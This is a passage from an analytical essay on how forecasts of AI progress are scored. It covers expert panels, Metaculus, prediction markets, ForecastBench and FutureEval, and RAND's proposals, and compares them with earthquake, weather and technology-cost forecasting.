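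The benchmarks also changed while forecasters were predicting results on them. The RE-Bench result for 2025 covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. Epoch corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. FrontierMath gained a harder fourth tier in the summer of 2025, and METR needed new tasks before it could measure horizons as long as 24 hours. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) set out to forecast dates for AI milestones but became an audit of why the records could not support such a forecast. It argues that an extrapolated date is meaningful only if the observations are comparable and the stated uncertainty allows for changes in how progress is measured.

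The forecasters did much of the grading themselves. To their credit, Lifland, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Todd all published results that reflected badly on them, but they also chose which forecasts to grade and how to settle doubtful cases. The persuasion tournament is stronger evidence because its organisers wrote the questions years in advance and scored other people's forecasts. Its next questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

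## Who scores AI forecasts, and what is missing

Lifland, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Todd graded their own AI forecasts because no one else was responsible for grading them. Seismologists have a testing centre grade theirs. Several organisations now do parts of this work for AI.

### The expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) started in June 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute plans to send its members new questions about once a month until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

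For most questions, the institute specifies the figure that will settle them. For example, panellists forecast how much private investment in AI the website Our World in Data will report for 2030, and the median expert said $260 billion, twice the 2024 figure. For some questions, the institute also publishes a projection of the existing trend, which gives scorers a baseline. The median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, against 6.8% if the trend continued. Panellists also explain their answers, so when a forecast fails, a scorer can look for the faulty step in the reasoning.

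LEAP's panellists don't all forecast at the same time. Its eighth survey was still open when METR published its result for Mythos on 8 May 2026. Someone answering on 9 May could have used that result, which wasn't available to anyone answering on 21 April. The Californian earthquake centre avoided this problem by running every program at midnight. The institute could record when each person answered and score early and late answers separately.

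### Questions that the panel will settle itself

No official statistic measures whether AI progress has been rapid or whether AGI exists. For questions like these, the institute plans to treat the panel's own later opinion as the outcome.

The first survey described three versions of 2030. In the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. Each panellist forecast what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each version best matched what had happened.

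The average expert expected 23% of the panel to pick rapid progress. In November 2025 the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and readers objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose one panellist expects progress to be near the border between "moderate" and "rapid", so that 23% of the panel pick "rapid" and everyone else picks "moderate". She answers 23%, although she is sure that "rapid" will lose the vote. Another sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone picks "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody does. His average is also 23%, but the most likely result is zero, and it's unclear from the question which number he should give.

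By early December the institute had accepted the criticism and reworded the result as a forecast of how the panel would vote. Readers also objected that the "slow" option already assumes a good deal of progress and that nobody could choose less. One of the researchers replied that anyone who expected less could still pick "slow" as the closest match. That makes the votes easy to count, but it groups a world much like 2025 with one in which AI does much of the freelance programming.

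In its eighth survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in a similar way. It reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would be by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The 2050 date therefore leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree before 2100. With that included, the conditional chance must reach 62.5% for the overall chance to reach 50% (0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50). That happens about halfway between 2050 and 2065, so the experts' even-chance date is roughly 2057. The figure is approximate because it combines medians from separate answers.

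A vote lets people judge AI as it turns out to be, without guessing the right tests decades ahead. But the voters are also the forecasters, whereas earthquake modellers don't vote on whether an earthquake happened. A panellist who forecast AGI by 2035 has some incentive to vote in 2035 that it has arrived. LEAP is also due to end in 2028, so somebody will have to reassemble the panel in 2030 to vote on the three scenarios, and perhaps decades later to vote on AGI. If the sceptics have dropped out by then, their absence could change the result.

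### Metaculus and the markets

Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, settles its AGI questions by tests instead of votes. In its best-known question, AGI arrives when a single system can pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to catch it out, assemble a complicated model car, average at least 90% on MMLU's exam questions, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems.

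*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report by the research organisation RAND, puts the median Metaculus forecast for AGI at about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026. According to the report, the site's criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI. A system could pass all four tests and still be unable to run a hospital ward. The question could also resolve too late, because the date depends on the hardest test. If no robot can assemble the car until 2040, the question will stay open until then, even if AI is doing most office work by 2030.

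Tests written years ahead can also become less informative. The RAND report cites research in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options in MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests that it had seen some of the questions in training. A high MMLU score may now be weaker evidence of ability than it was when Metaculus adopted the test.

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. A price of 60 cents corresponds roughly to a 60% chance. This works well for next month's events and badly for distant ones, because traders' money is tied up until the end. Suppose traders agree on a 60% chance of AGI by 2040 and could earn 4% a year elsewhere. If the contract pays out in 2040, fourteen years from now, it is worth 0.60 / 1.04¹⁴ today, or about 35 cents. The opposite contract is worth 0.40 / 1.04¹⁴, or about 23 cents, so nobody gains by betting against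 AGI until the price of the first contract passes 77 cents. Traders therefore have no reason to correct any price between 35 and 77 cents. A market that paid interest on traders' money would narrow this range.

The RAND report adds that few people trade on distant questions, so a rich participant with a stake in AI companies could move the price. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that markets and Metaculus cover only a small sample of questions of general interest, and that people game the resolution criteria.

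### Yearly surveys and self-graded records

The AI Digest survey covers only the next year, so its forecasts can be scored without a long wait. Because Epoch AI analysed the results, the forecasters didn't score themselves. But the 2025 survey had only about a dozen questions.

Nathan Benaich also grades predictions yearly, scoring those in each *State of AI Report* himself in the next edition. He fixes their wording in advance by publishing them, which most public figures don't do. But the predictions carry no probabilities, so a failed guess counts the same as a failed near-certainty. He will also have to decide what he meant by "AGI 2027" before he can grade it.

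Outsiders can keep such records for other people, as AI Forecast Ledger does. Each item in the site's *The Wire* (2026) quotes a news article and links to an archived copy. In October the site connected the claim that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 to a study that found AI coding agents produced more code but no more finished software.

### When the outcome data fail

In all of these arrangements, the outcome often comes from an AI company or from a benchmark that its makers can change. OpenAI made one of the AI Digest survey's questions for 2025 impossible to score when it dropped persuasion from its danger ratings. If it had kept the category and changed what counted as "high", the organisers could still have calculated a score, but it would have meant little and the problem would have been less visible.

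In the same survey, Epoch AI's late correction of the OSWorld result cut the forecasters' skill score on that question from 0.85 to 0.74. Seismologists also face late corrections but plan for them, so the Japanese testing centre waits six months before scoring anything.

A benchmark can also become too easy for forecasts of its scores to show much skill. According to the RAND report, GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and many leading models have since scored in the high 80s. Anyone who forecasts 88% for the next model will be nearly right, even without knowing anything about AI. The best score on FrontierMath reached 94% in September 2026, so a forecast of no change can be wrong by at most six points.

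Companies are sometimes involved in the tests used to score their models. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. Outsiders therefore had to take that record score partly on trust, although this doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. Anyone scoring a forecast of Maverick's rank would have had to decide which version counted.

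### AI systems as forecasters

ForecastBench and FutureEval have solved many of these problems for forecasts that AI systems make. Those forecasts are mostly about subjects such as elections, prices, wars and sport, rather than about AI.

According to Epoch AI, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench collects new questions and outcomes every night. Some questions come from templates and concern later values of public data series, such as share prices or counts of armed conflicts. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Each round has 500 questions, and if a question has a market price, forecasters see that price as it stood at the start of the round. AI teams submit their probabilities before the outcomes exist. A system joins a provisional leaderboard once at least 225 of its data-series questions have outcomes, usually after about ten days, and the main leaderboard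 50 days after submission.

Metaculus runs FutureEval, which has three parts (*FutureEval*, 2026). Metaculus runs the major AI models itself on one fixed prompt, so any difference in score comes from the model. Outside developers enter their own forecasting bots for cash prizes. A team of experienced human forecasters, called Pros, answers some of the same questions. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions and ten Pros on 99 of them. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that no bot could copy them. It chose the ten bots for its "bot team" by their results on the questions the Pros did not answer, because choosing them by the 99 shared questions would have made the bots look better than they were.

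Metaculus scores the bot team against the Pros on a scale based on the log score. Dividing by 100 gives roughly the information gain per question. In the second quarter of 2025 the bot team scored −20.03, which means it gave the actual outcomes about 18% less probability than the Pros did, on a geometric average. In spring 2026 it scored −1.25, or about 1% less. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, which is too small a gap to distinguish from luck.

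A gap that small is very hard to measure. The 95% range for the spring score ran from −4.87 to 2.37. Metaculus would need about 800 shared questions, instead of 99, to show that a true gap of 1.25 points wasn't luck. Individual humans still did better than individual bots. In the summer, four of the ten Pros beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

ForecastBench has produced a similar result. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still modestly ahead. They also cited a podcast in which the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. Nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported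 that several systems, the best of them from the company Cassi AI, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap like the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputes this. It has a commercial interest, but it raises real problems with the test. The superforecasters last forecast for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on the 2026 questions. Some superforecasters on LEAP's panel had warned about this before the July result. When asked when AI would win on ForecastBench, they said the design made an early win for AI more likely, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The institute accepts that its comparison grows less reliable over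 time, and in July it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

The other problem is that the top systems may simply be repeating the market prices they see, as Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues. *The Copier Line* tests this by using the copied price as a baseline. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 scored worse than the price they had seen, and none clearly beat it. A system that only matched the price would still look like a superforecaster on those questions, but it would be no help on a question that has no market.

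Researchers had also claimed parity earlier, based on retrospective tests. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's own analyses, discusses one system whose Brier score over two past rounds of ForecastBench was 0.108, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111. But the questions already had answers and the system could search the web, and its makers found leaked information in 1.65% of the search results. Their live test covered only 64 markets, too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from that of the market price.

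ForecastBench and FutureEval resemble an earthquake testing centre more closely than any project that scores forecasts about AI does. Their operators fix the scoring rules beforehand, collect forecasts before the events, add new questions on a schedule and score every entry. They also get hundreds of outcomes within months. The main difference is that earthquake modellers had to hand over their programs, while FutureEval's outside developers run their own bots. Metaculus invites these developers to enter an early version and improve it during the season, so a good score reflects those improvements as well as the original bot.

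Good AI forecasters can't yet replace tests of forecasts about AI. Alexander thinks AI systems now match or beat top humans on ordinary questions, but he calls AI progress an anomaly that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated every year. He reports that in the summer of 2026 those forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, but OpenAI's system solved one in September.

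### The arrangements compared

The columns of this table are the main features of an earthquake testing centre.

| | Forecasts fixed in advance | Outcome data independent of forecasters | Rules fixed in advance | Baseline competes | Models submitted as code | Independent operator | Enough events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake testing centre | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | For moderate earthquakes |
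| LEAP | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Some questions | No | Yes | Not yet |
| Metaculus AI questions | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | Short-range only |
| Prediction markets | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | Short-range only |
| AI Digest survey | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Self-graded records | Yes | Partly | Rarely | No | No | No | No |
| ForecastBench | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, few about AI |
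| FutureEval | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, few about AI |

The entries for outcome data are "partly" because AI companies often produce the numbers. An OpenAI employee who bets on the company's next benchmark score may already know it. FutureEval is less closely tied to the companies, although Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donate the computing credits that entrants use, according to Metaculus (2026). Those donations don't affect how Metaculus scores a question about car sales.

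The biggest gap in scoring AI forecasts is for those made by models. People have built models of AI progress, such as Cotra's "biological anchors", but nobody runs them on a schedule and scores their forecasts. John Crox checked the inputs to Cotra's model five years after her report.

### What RAND proposes

The RAND report concludes that the infrastructure for forecasting AGI is immature. Forecasters have no resolved AGI forecasts to calibrate against, benchmarks become saturated or can be gamed, and outsiders know little about AI companies' current capabilities. Independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the influential models or check them for coding errors.

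RAND discloses that language models wrote most of the text and that its researchers checked it, but some errors remain. The report repeats Armstrong and Sotala's mistaken finding that experts' AI predictions looked no different from other people's. In one passage, it also gives the wrong definition of HLMI for the AI Impacts survey. It uses an older and easier one, the ability to do "most human professions" as well as a typical person, but the survey asked about every task. The report's figures are therefore better taken from the original sources, though its conclusion about infrastructure doesn't depend on either mistake.

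RAND's researchers want outside teams to rebuild the biological anchors model and others like it, find out which assumptions most affect the predicted dates, and develop alternatives with a different structure. They also want "red teams" to look for conditions in which the leading forecasts would fail. They argue that forecasters should be independent of the organisations whose future they are forecasting, and that evaluators outside the AI companies should continually write new tests and keep some of them secret.

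To identify good forecasters, RAND proposes frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. They would be modelled on one that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015, which identified people who regularly beat the baselines. Organisers could then give the best performers more weight on distant questions, though RAND admits that nobody knows how to carry such weights over to long-range forecasts. There is reason to doubt that they would carry over, since the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's organisers found no link between short-range accuracy and views about long-range risk.

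RAND also asks for forecasts of what a decision would change, such as how AGI dates would move if governments cut investment. These are hard to score because only one of the two futures happens. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute is trying to avoid this problem by using the strategy game *Freeciv*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and check an AI system's forecasts for both branches. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. A game is much simpler than the world economy, so success there would be only a first step.

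Nobody appears to have proposed a testing centre like CSEP for AI forecasts. RAND's tournaments and secret tests would supply some of its parts, but not a common format. Cotra's model gives a date for AI that could transform the economy, METR's trend gives a task length, and AI Impacts' surveys give a year for HLMI, so no two of them forecast the same event. The organisers of California's earthquake forecast tests dealt with this problem by requiring every modeller to fill in the same grid.

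A centre for testing AI forecasts could ask every entrant each month for the probability that the best score on each of ten tests will pass certain levels within a year. It could compare the answers with a baseline that assumes the existing trend in scores continues. METR's trend could supply forecasts immediately for tests of task length. Cotra's model would need extra assumptions to turn computing power into test scores. If its forecasts then did badly, its supporters could blame those assumptions and keep the model's predicted date.

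## How far the comparison with AI holds

People who doubt predicted dates for AGI often point to the older failures. Written out in steps, their argument is:

1. Earthquake prediction, economic forecasting and fusion power had confident forecasters who showed little skill.
2. AI timelines resemble those forecasts in the ways that matter.
3. A date for AGI therefore deserves little trust.

Many add that the date is probably too early. Muehlhauser had come across that view by 2016, when he checked what people had actually predicted in the 1950s and 1960s.

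### Fields chosen for their failures

The claim that the older programmes failed is mostly true, though it leaves out forecasts that worked, such as those of aftershocks and of economic growth in the current quarter. A bigger problem is that writers choose these three fields because their predictions failed, and a list made that way would show failure however good forecasting is in general.

In 1922 weather forecasting would have belonged on the list of failed prediction programmes. That year the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson published a trial calculation of how air pressure over Germany had changed over six hours one day in 1910. He got a rise of 145 hectopascals, roughly the difference between a strong high and the eye of a fierce hurricane, when the real pressure had barely changed. But his idea of calculating the weather from the laws of physics was sound, and by 1950 meteorologists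 had made a simplified version work on a computer. By the late 2010s a five-day forecast was about as accurate as a one-day forecast had been in 1980.

Meteorologists had advantages that seismologists lacked. They knew the equations that govern moving air, and satellites and balloons measured the state of the atmosphere every few hours. They also learned the next day whether they had been right. A forecaster who covers 100 cities gets 36,500 outcomes a year, many of them related, while the Californian earthquake test produced 31 in five years. Still, small errors in the starting measurements grow until detailed forecasts lose their value beyond about two weeks.

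AI forecasters get some of the feedback that weather forecasters get, because companies release models every few months. But they have no equations that turn computing power into the ability to do a job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* contrasts the competing research groups and decades of refinement in weather forecasting with the few models and modellers in AGI forecasting. The improvement in weather forecasts is therefore a reason to expect better forecasts of next year's AI systems, but a weaker reason to trust a predicted date for AGI.

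### What cost trends can tell us

Technology costs are a closer comparison, since many AI forecasters also extend trends. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected the costs of 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They pretended to stand at each past date, fitted six formulas to the earlier data and forecast the later costs. Two simple formulas did well:

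Moore's law: cost = a × e^(−mt)

Wright's law: cost = b × (total produced so far)^(−w)

Moore's law relates falling costs to time, and Wright's law relates them to the total amount produced. Wright's law did slightly better. The two are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially, and when it does, Wright's law also has costs falling at a constant rate over time. One formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it. The large economic models had similarly lost to simple equations. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the errors of the two laws usually have the same sign and a similar size. Agreement between them therefore adds little evidence for a forecast.

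Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong such extrapolations should be. They assumed that the logarithm of a cost moves each year by an average amount plus a random shock. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on the last m yearly changes, the expected squared error is then proportional to

τ + τ²/m

The formula's first term accounts for accumulated shocks. The second accounts for error in estimating the average rate, which matters more the further ahead the forecast looks. When the rate is estimated from five yearly changes, the formula gives 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 30 for one ten years ahead. The typical error is the square root of these values, so it is five times as large at ten years. With sixteen yearly changes, it is about four times as large. Real errors were larger than the formula predicted because a shock in one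 year tends to carry over into the next, so Farmer and Lafond added a correction. The corrected formula matched the errors of 6,391 test forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies.

They then applied it to solar panels, whose price had fallen by about 10% a year to 82 cents per watt in 2013. Their figures imply a median price of about 15 cents in 2030. The 95% range runs from about 2 cents to $1.20, with a 5% chance that panels would cost more than in 2013. The range is sixtyfold even though the trend is based on 33 years of data. Forecasters who extend AI trends have far fewer years of data, and few of them publish ranges that wide.

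This evidence also has a selection problem. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including American nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which to drop. Leaving them out makes extrapolation look more reliable, just as a list of famous failures makes the sceptics' case look stronger. Even among the technologies they kept, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond about eleven years.

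Extrapolation is also less reliable for young technologies. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, found that equally defensible versions of Wright's law gave very different projections from the same learning rate. Asking experts for future costs isn't a good substitute, especially in new fields. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a better method, in which experts judge only how complex a design is and how much it must be altered for each customer. Researchers then look up how fast costs fell for similar products. When tested in hindsight on solar panels, wind turbines and concentrated solar power, the method gave cost ranges that overlapped 83–100% with the real costs.

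Cost trends help forecast one part of an AI timeline, the price of computing, which Cotra forecast fairly well. They don't show how much computing AGI needs, just as fusion's triple product didn't show when a plant would sell electricity.

### An event that happens once

Earthquakes recur, so a seismologist with a bad model eventually makes enough wrong forecasts to reveal the problem. AGI will arrive once, if at all, and by then it will be too late to choose between forecasters. Anyone scoring them earlier has to use substitutes, either their forecasts for nearer dates or their forecasts of related events.

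Most old long-range forecasts are useless for assessing how well such forecasting works. *How feasible is long range forecasting* quotes Muehlhauser's finding that they were often too vague to judge or impossible to check, and that forecasters rarely said how confident they were. Open Philanthropy, which published his study, points out that even a precise forecast can become uncheckable if a government stops collecting the figure it predicts.

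The best exception comes from Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose work led to the term "superforecaster". In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists and other well-informed people to estimate the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, after the last deadline had passed in 2022. The table converts their average Brier scores into skill, measured against a baseline forecast that always equals the average rate at which such events happened.

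| Topic | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Border changes | 0.24 | 0.28 |

All the forecasters showed some skill, even against a baseline that used hindsight. Specialists were clearly better than non-specialists on nuclear weapons but no better on borders, even at short range. As the forecast period lengthened, accuracy fell about two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons.

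The study had only 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Most spent about an hour on the nuclear questions, and 65% of all their answers were zero. India, Pakistan and North Korea were the only new nuclear powers. The experts' lead grew when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had also built a bomb, and disappeared when they assumed that a nuclear war had happened. They had also chosen questions about things that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance.

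Still, it suggests that short-range accuracy is a guide to long-range accuracy when both concern similar events. The 5-year and 25-year questions were about the same kind of event with the same causes, so a specialist who understood Pakistan's weapons programme in 1997 had knowledge that stayed useful. In AI, the questions change in kind as the horizon lengthens, from a benchmark score next year to whether machines can do every job in 2050. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found no link between accuracy on near-term questions and opinions on long-term ones. A good record of forecasting METR's time horizons is therefore a decent reason to trust a forecaster on time horizons two years from now, but a much weaker reason to trust them on AGI.

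Better substitute questions may narrow the gap between what can be scored and the vague ideas people care about. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) describes bundles of overlapping questions, such as several definitions of AGI, which capture a vague idea better than any single question. Bundles take more work to write, and forecasters can find near-identical questions dull. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts which nearer events would most change their view of AI risk. A benchmark score that would not change anyone's expected date for AGI is a poor substitute, even if it is easy to score.

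Scorers can also check long-range forecasts for consistency without waiting for the outcome. If an event has the same chance f of happening every year, its chance of happening within T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T, so a 1% yearly risk becomes 63% over a century. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance within 5 years and 15% within 25. This implies a chance of about 2% a year for the first five years and 0.3% a year afterwards. That could be reasonable if she expects computing power to stop growing. Without such a reason, she has probably made the common mistake of failing to adjust for the longer period.

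### Money, and forecasts that change the outcome

Fusion's planners could blame missed dates on a lack of funding, but AI forecasters so far can't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a CNBC report that the largest technology companies planned to spend more than $300 billion in 2025 as the AI race intensified. Private fusion companies have raised about $13 billion in total, judging by Commonwealth Fusion Systems' share. AI companies also sell each generation of models, while a fusion experiment earns nothing until someone builds a plant.

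AI's present pace of growth may not last. Tokamaks stopped setting records when the next machine became too expensive to build quickly. If AI spending had to double every year to sustain the present pace, $300 billion in 2025 would become $9.6 trillion in 2030, nearly a third of what the whole American economy produced in 2025. Ignoring this spending limit is safer when extrapolating to 2028 than to 2035.

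Forecasts also influence financial decisions, which can change the outcome. Seismologists' expectations do not affect earthquakes, but a central bank that expects a recession can cut interest rates and perhaps prevent it. In technology, forecasts more often help bring about what they predict. Gordon Moore, who predicted the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, said such a prediction becomes "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because companies fear falling behind it. The American chip industry used his prediction as the baseline for its shared plans.

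A confident date for AGI can similarly attract investors and engineers and so bring AGI nearer. The forecaster may then score well because she persuaded people, even if she understood the technology no better than her rivals. Early dates can also alarm governments into passing regulations that slow the work. Anyone scoring AI forecasts therefore has to account for their effect on AI progress.

### Wide errors and late arrivals

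Sceptics who claim that AGI will come later than predicted must also assume that forecasters usually predict dates that are too early. Poor forecasting skill alone implies only that errors will be large, in either direction.

It matters a good deal in practice whether forecasters are biased towards early dates or simply inaccurate. Suppose a survey gives a median date of 2045, with a bell-shaped distribution and an 80% chance that AGI arrives between 2035 and 2055. The chance of AGI by 2032 is then about 5%. Correcting for a bias towards early dates by making every date ten years later cuts that chance to 0.2%. But someone who thinks the forecasters are inaccurate should widen the range instead, and doubling its width raises the chance to 20%. Distrust of forecasters' skill is therefore a reason to take early dates more seriously.

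Recent results favour widening the range of AI forecasts over discounting them for hype. In April 2026, AI experts expected METR's 80% time horizon to grow from an hour and a half to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A sceptic who assumed progress at half that speed would have predicted about 2.3 hours, and a model reached 3.1 hours in May. Discounting for hype would have made most forecasts of AI capability since 2021 worse. But some of the experts Alexander spoke to doubt that forecasters have a special problem with AI, and many of the misses share one cause, the arrival of reasoning models.

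A discount does help with company leaders' promises, which Todd found slightly too optimistic. Outside AI, the direction of error varies too. Farmer and Lafond report that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for decades, whereas *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many projections for solar panels and batteries have been too pessimistic. The over-optimistic forecasts were mostly for large plants built one at a time, and the pessimistic ones were for mass-produced goods. Software is closer to the mass-produced goods, but physical tasks such as wiring houses are closer to the plants.

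### Should governments use the probabilities?

The case against using AI forecasts in policy is strongest for the risk of human extinction, where the evidence is thinnest. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction risk.

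Insurers estimate risk from past cases, but there are no past cases of AI wiping out a species like ours. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact from physics and thousands of smaller impacts, much as seismologists use the Gutenberg–Richter law. No such law connects small AI accidents to extinction, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their judgements differ enormously. In the persuasion tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters said close to zero.

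Track records can't settle which group to believe, because exaggerating small risks barely changes a forecaster's score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true chance of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. Telling them apart would take about 100 million forecasts with the log score, or a trillion with the Brier score. The log score also gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to round up.

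They accept forecasts of AI milestones, where skill is measurable, but warn that the milestones can be defined in ways that make them too easy to reach to mean much. A Metaculus question gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. They agree with the figure but think it shows little, because the question depended on exam results.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that everyone makes forecasts anyway, and that putting them in numbers exposes disagreements that words hide. She pointed to Metaculus's forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still ruling it out. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example shows what a crowd can do when a question resolves within weeks and there is a stream of news about troops, but extinction forecasts have neither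 a quick resolution nor comparable news.

Her argument for numbers holds up better, because readers can check numbers for consistency. Her own example contains an error that no one could have caught if she had written "negligible" instead of giving figures. She imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, sees a 1% chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise that estimate to one in a thousand if the attack came. Those figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the starting estimate.

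The Doom Debates podcast *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accused the pair of misunderstanding how probability works for one-off events. But they accept such probabilities in principle and object that nobody can justify these particular ones. A reader of their essay made a better objection, asking how they can be confident that restricting AI development would increase the risk if the risk is too uncertain to estimate. They answer that whoever wants to limit people's freedom carries the burden of proof. That is a political principle, and the uncertainty doesn't favour it over the opposite one, which many people hold about dangerous technology.

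### Who gains from a date

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasts of AI risk tend to be too high because of who makes them. People often become AI researchers because they believe the technology will change the world, and in the AI safety community a high estimate of the chance of doom can signal membership. The forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI. Company leaders benefit from predicting early dates for AGI because this helps them raise money.

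The sceptics and referees have interests too. Hickman worked for Metaculus when she defended forecasting, and Narayanan and Kapoor have publicly committed themselves to the view that AI is a "normal technology". Forecasters and AI companies also share friends and incentives, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes, so their errors may be in the same direction, in which case averaging their answers would not cancel the errors out.

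Having an interest in a forecast is a reason to check for bias, and Tetlock's data make that possible. He and his colleagues expected nuclear specialists to exaggerate the spread of nuclear weapons, because it made their work seem more important. The specialists did overestimate it, but by less than everyone else. Something similar may be true in AI. Narayanan and Kapoor trust superforecasters more than AI experts on extinction, citing research in which trained forecasters beat specialists. But on the tournament's four resolved questions about AI capabilities, the experts did better than the superforecasters. Results on four related questions can't settle who is right about extinction, but they weaken the assumption that the more alarmed group must be the more biased one.

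### Forecasts as scenarios

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes that governments stop arguing over the most likely date and treat forecasts as scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing how probable it is. They ask whether it is plausible, whether it would matter a great deal and whether they are unprepared for it. AGI by 2030 meets all three conditions, as does a long plateau in AI progress.

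But nearly any disaster passes this test. The RAND researchers concede that reasoning of this kind could justify almost unlimited spending on precautions, so planners still need rough odds to decide how much to spend on each scenario. The precision they need depends on the decision. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on preparations that would prevent $20 billion of damage if AGI arrives within five years. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of that is above 5%. Ministers then need to decide between a forecast of 1% and one of 10%, but not between 10% and 40%.

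Some decisions can wait for evidence. RAND suggests tying safety rules to the demonstrated abilities of AI systems, and help for workers to measured effects on jobs, while building the capacity for both early. One possible signal for revisiting plans is an AI system that completes software projects of several weeks by itself. The researchers are wary of making such signals automatic triggers, because AI has already passed professional exams and outgrown one benchmark after another, and no single milestone has changed policy much.
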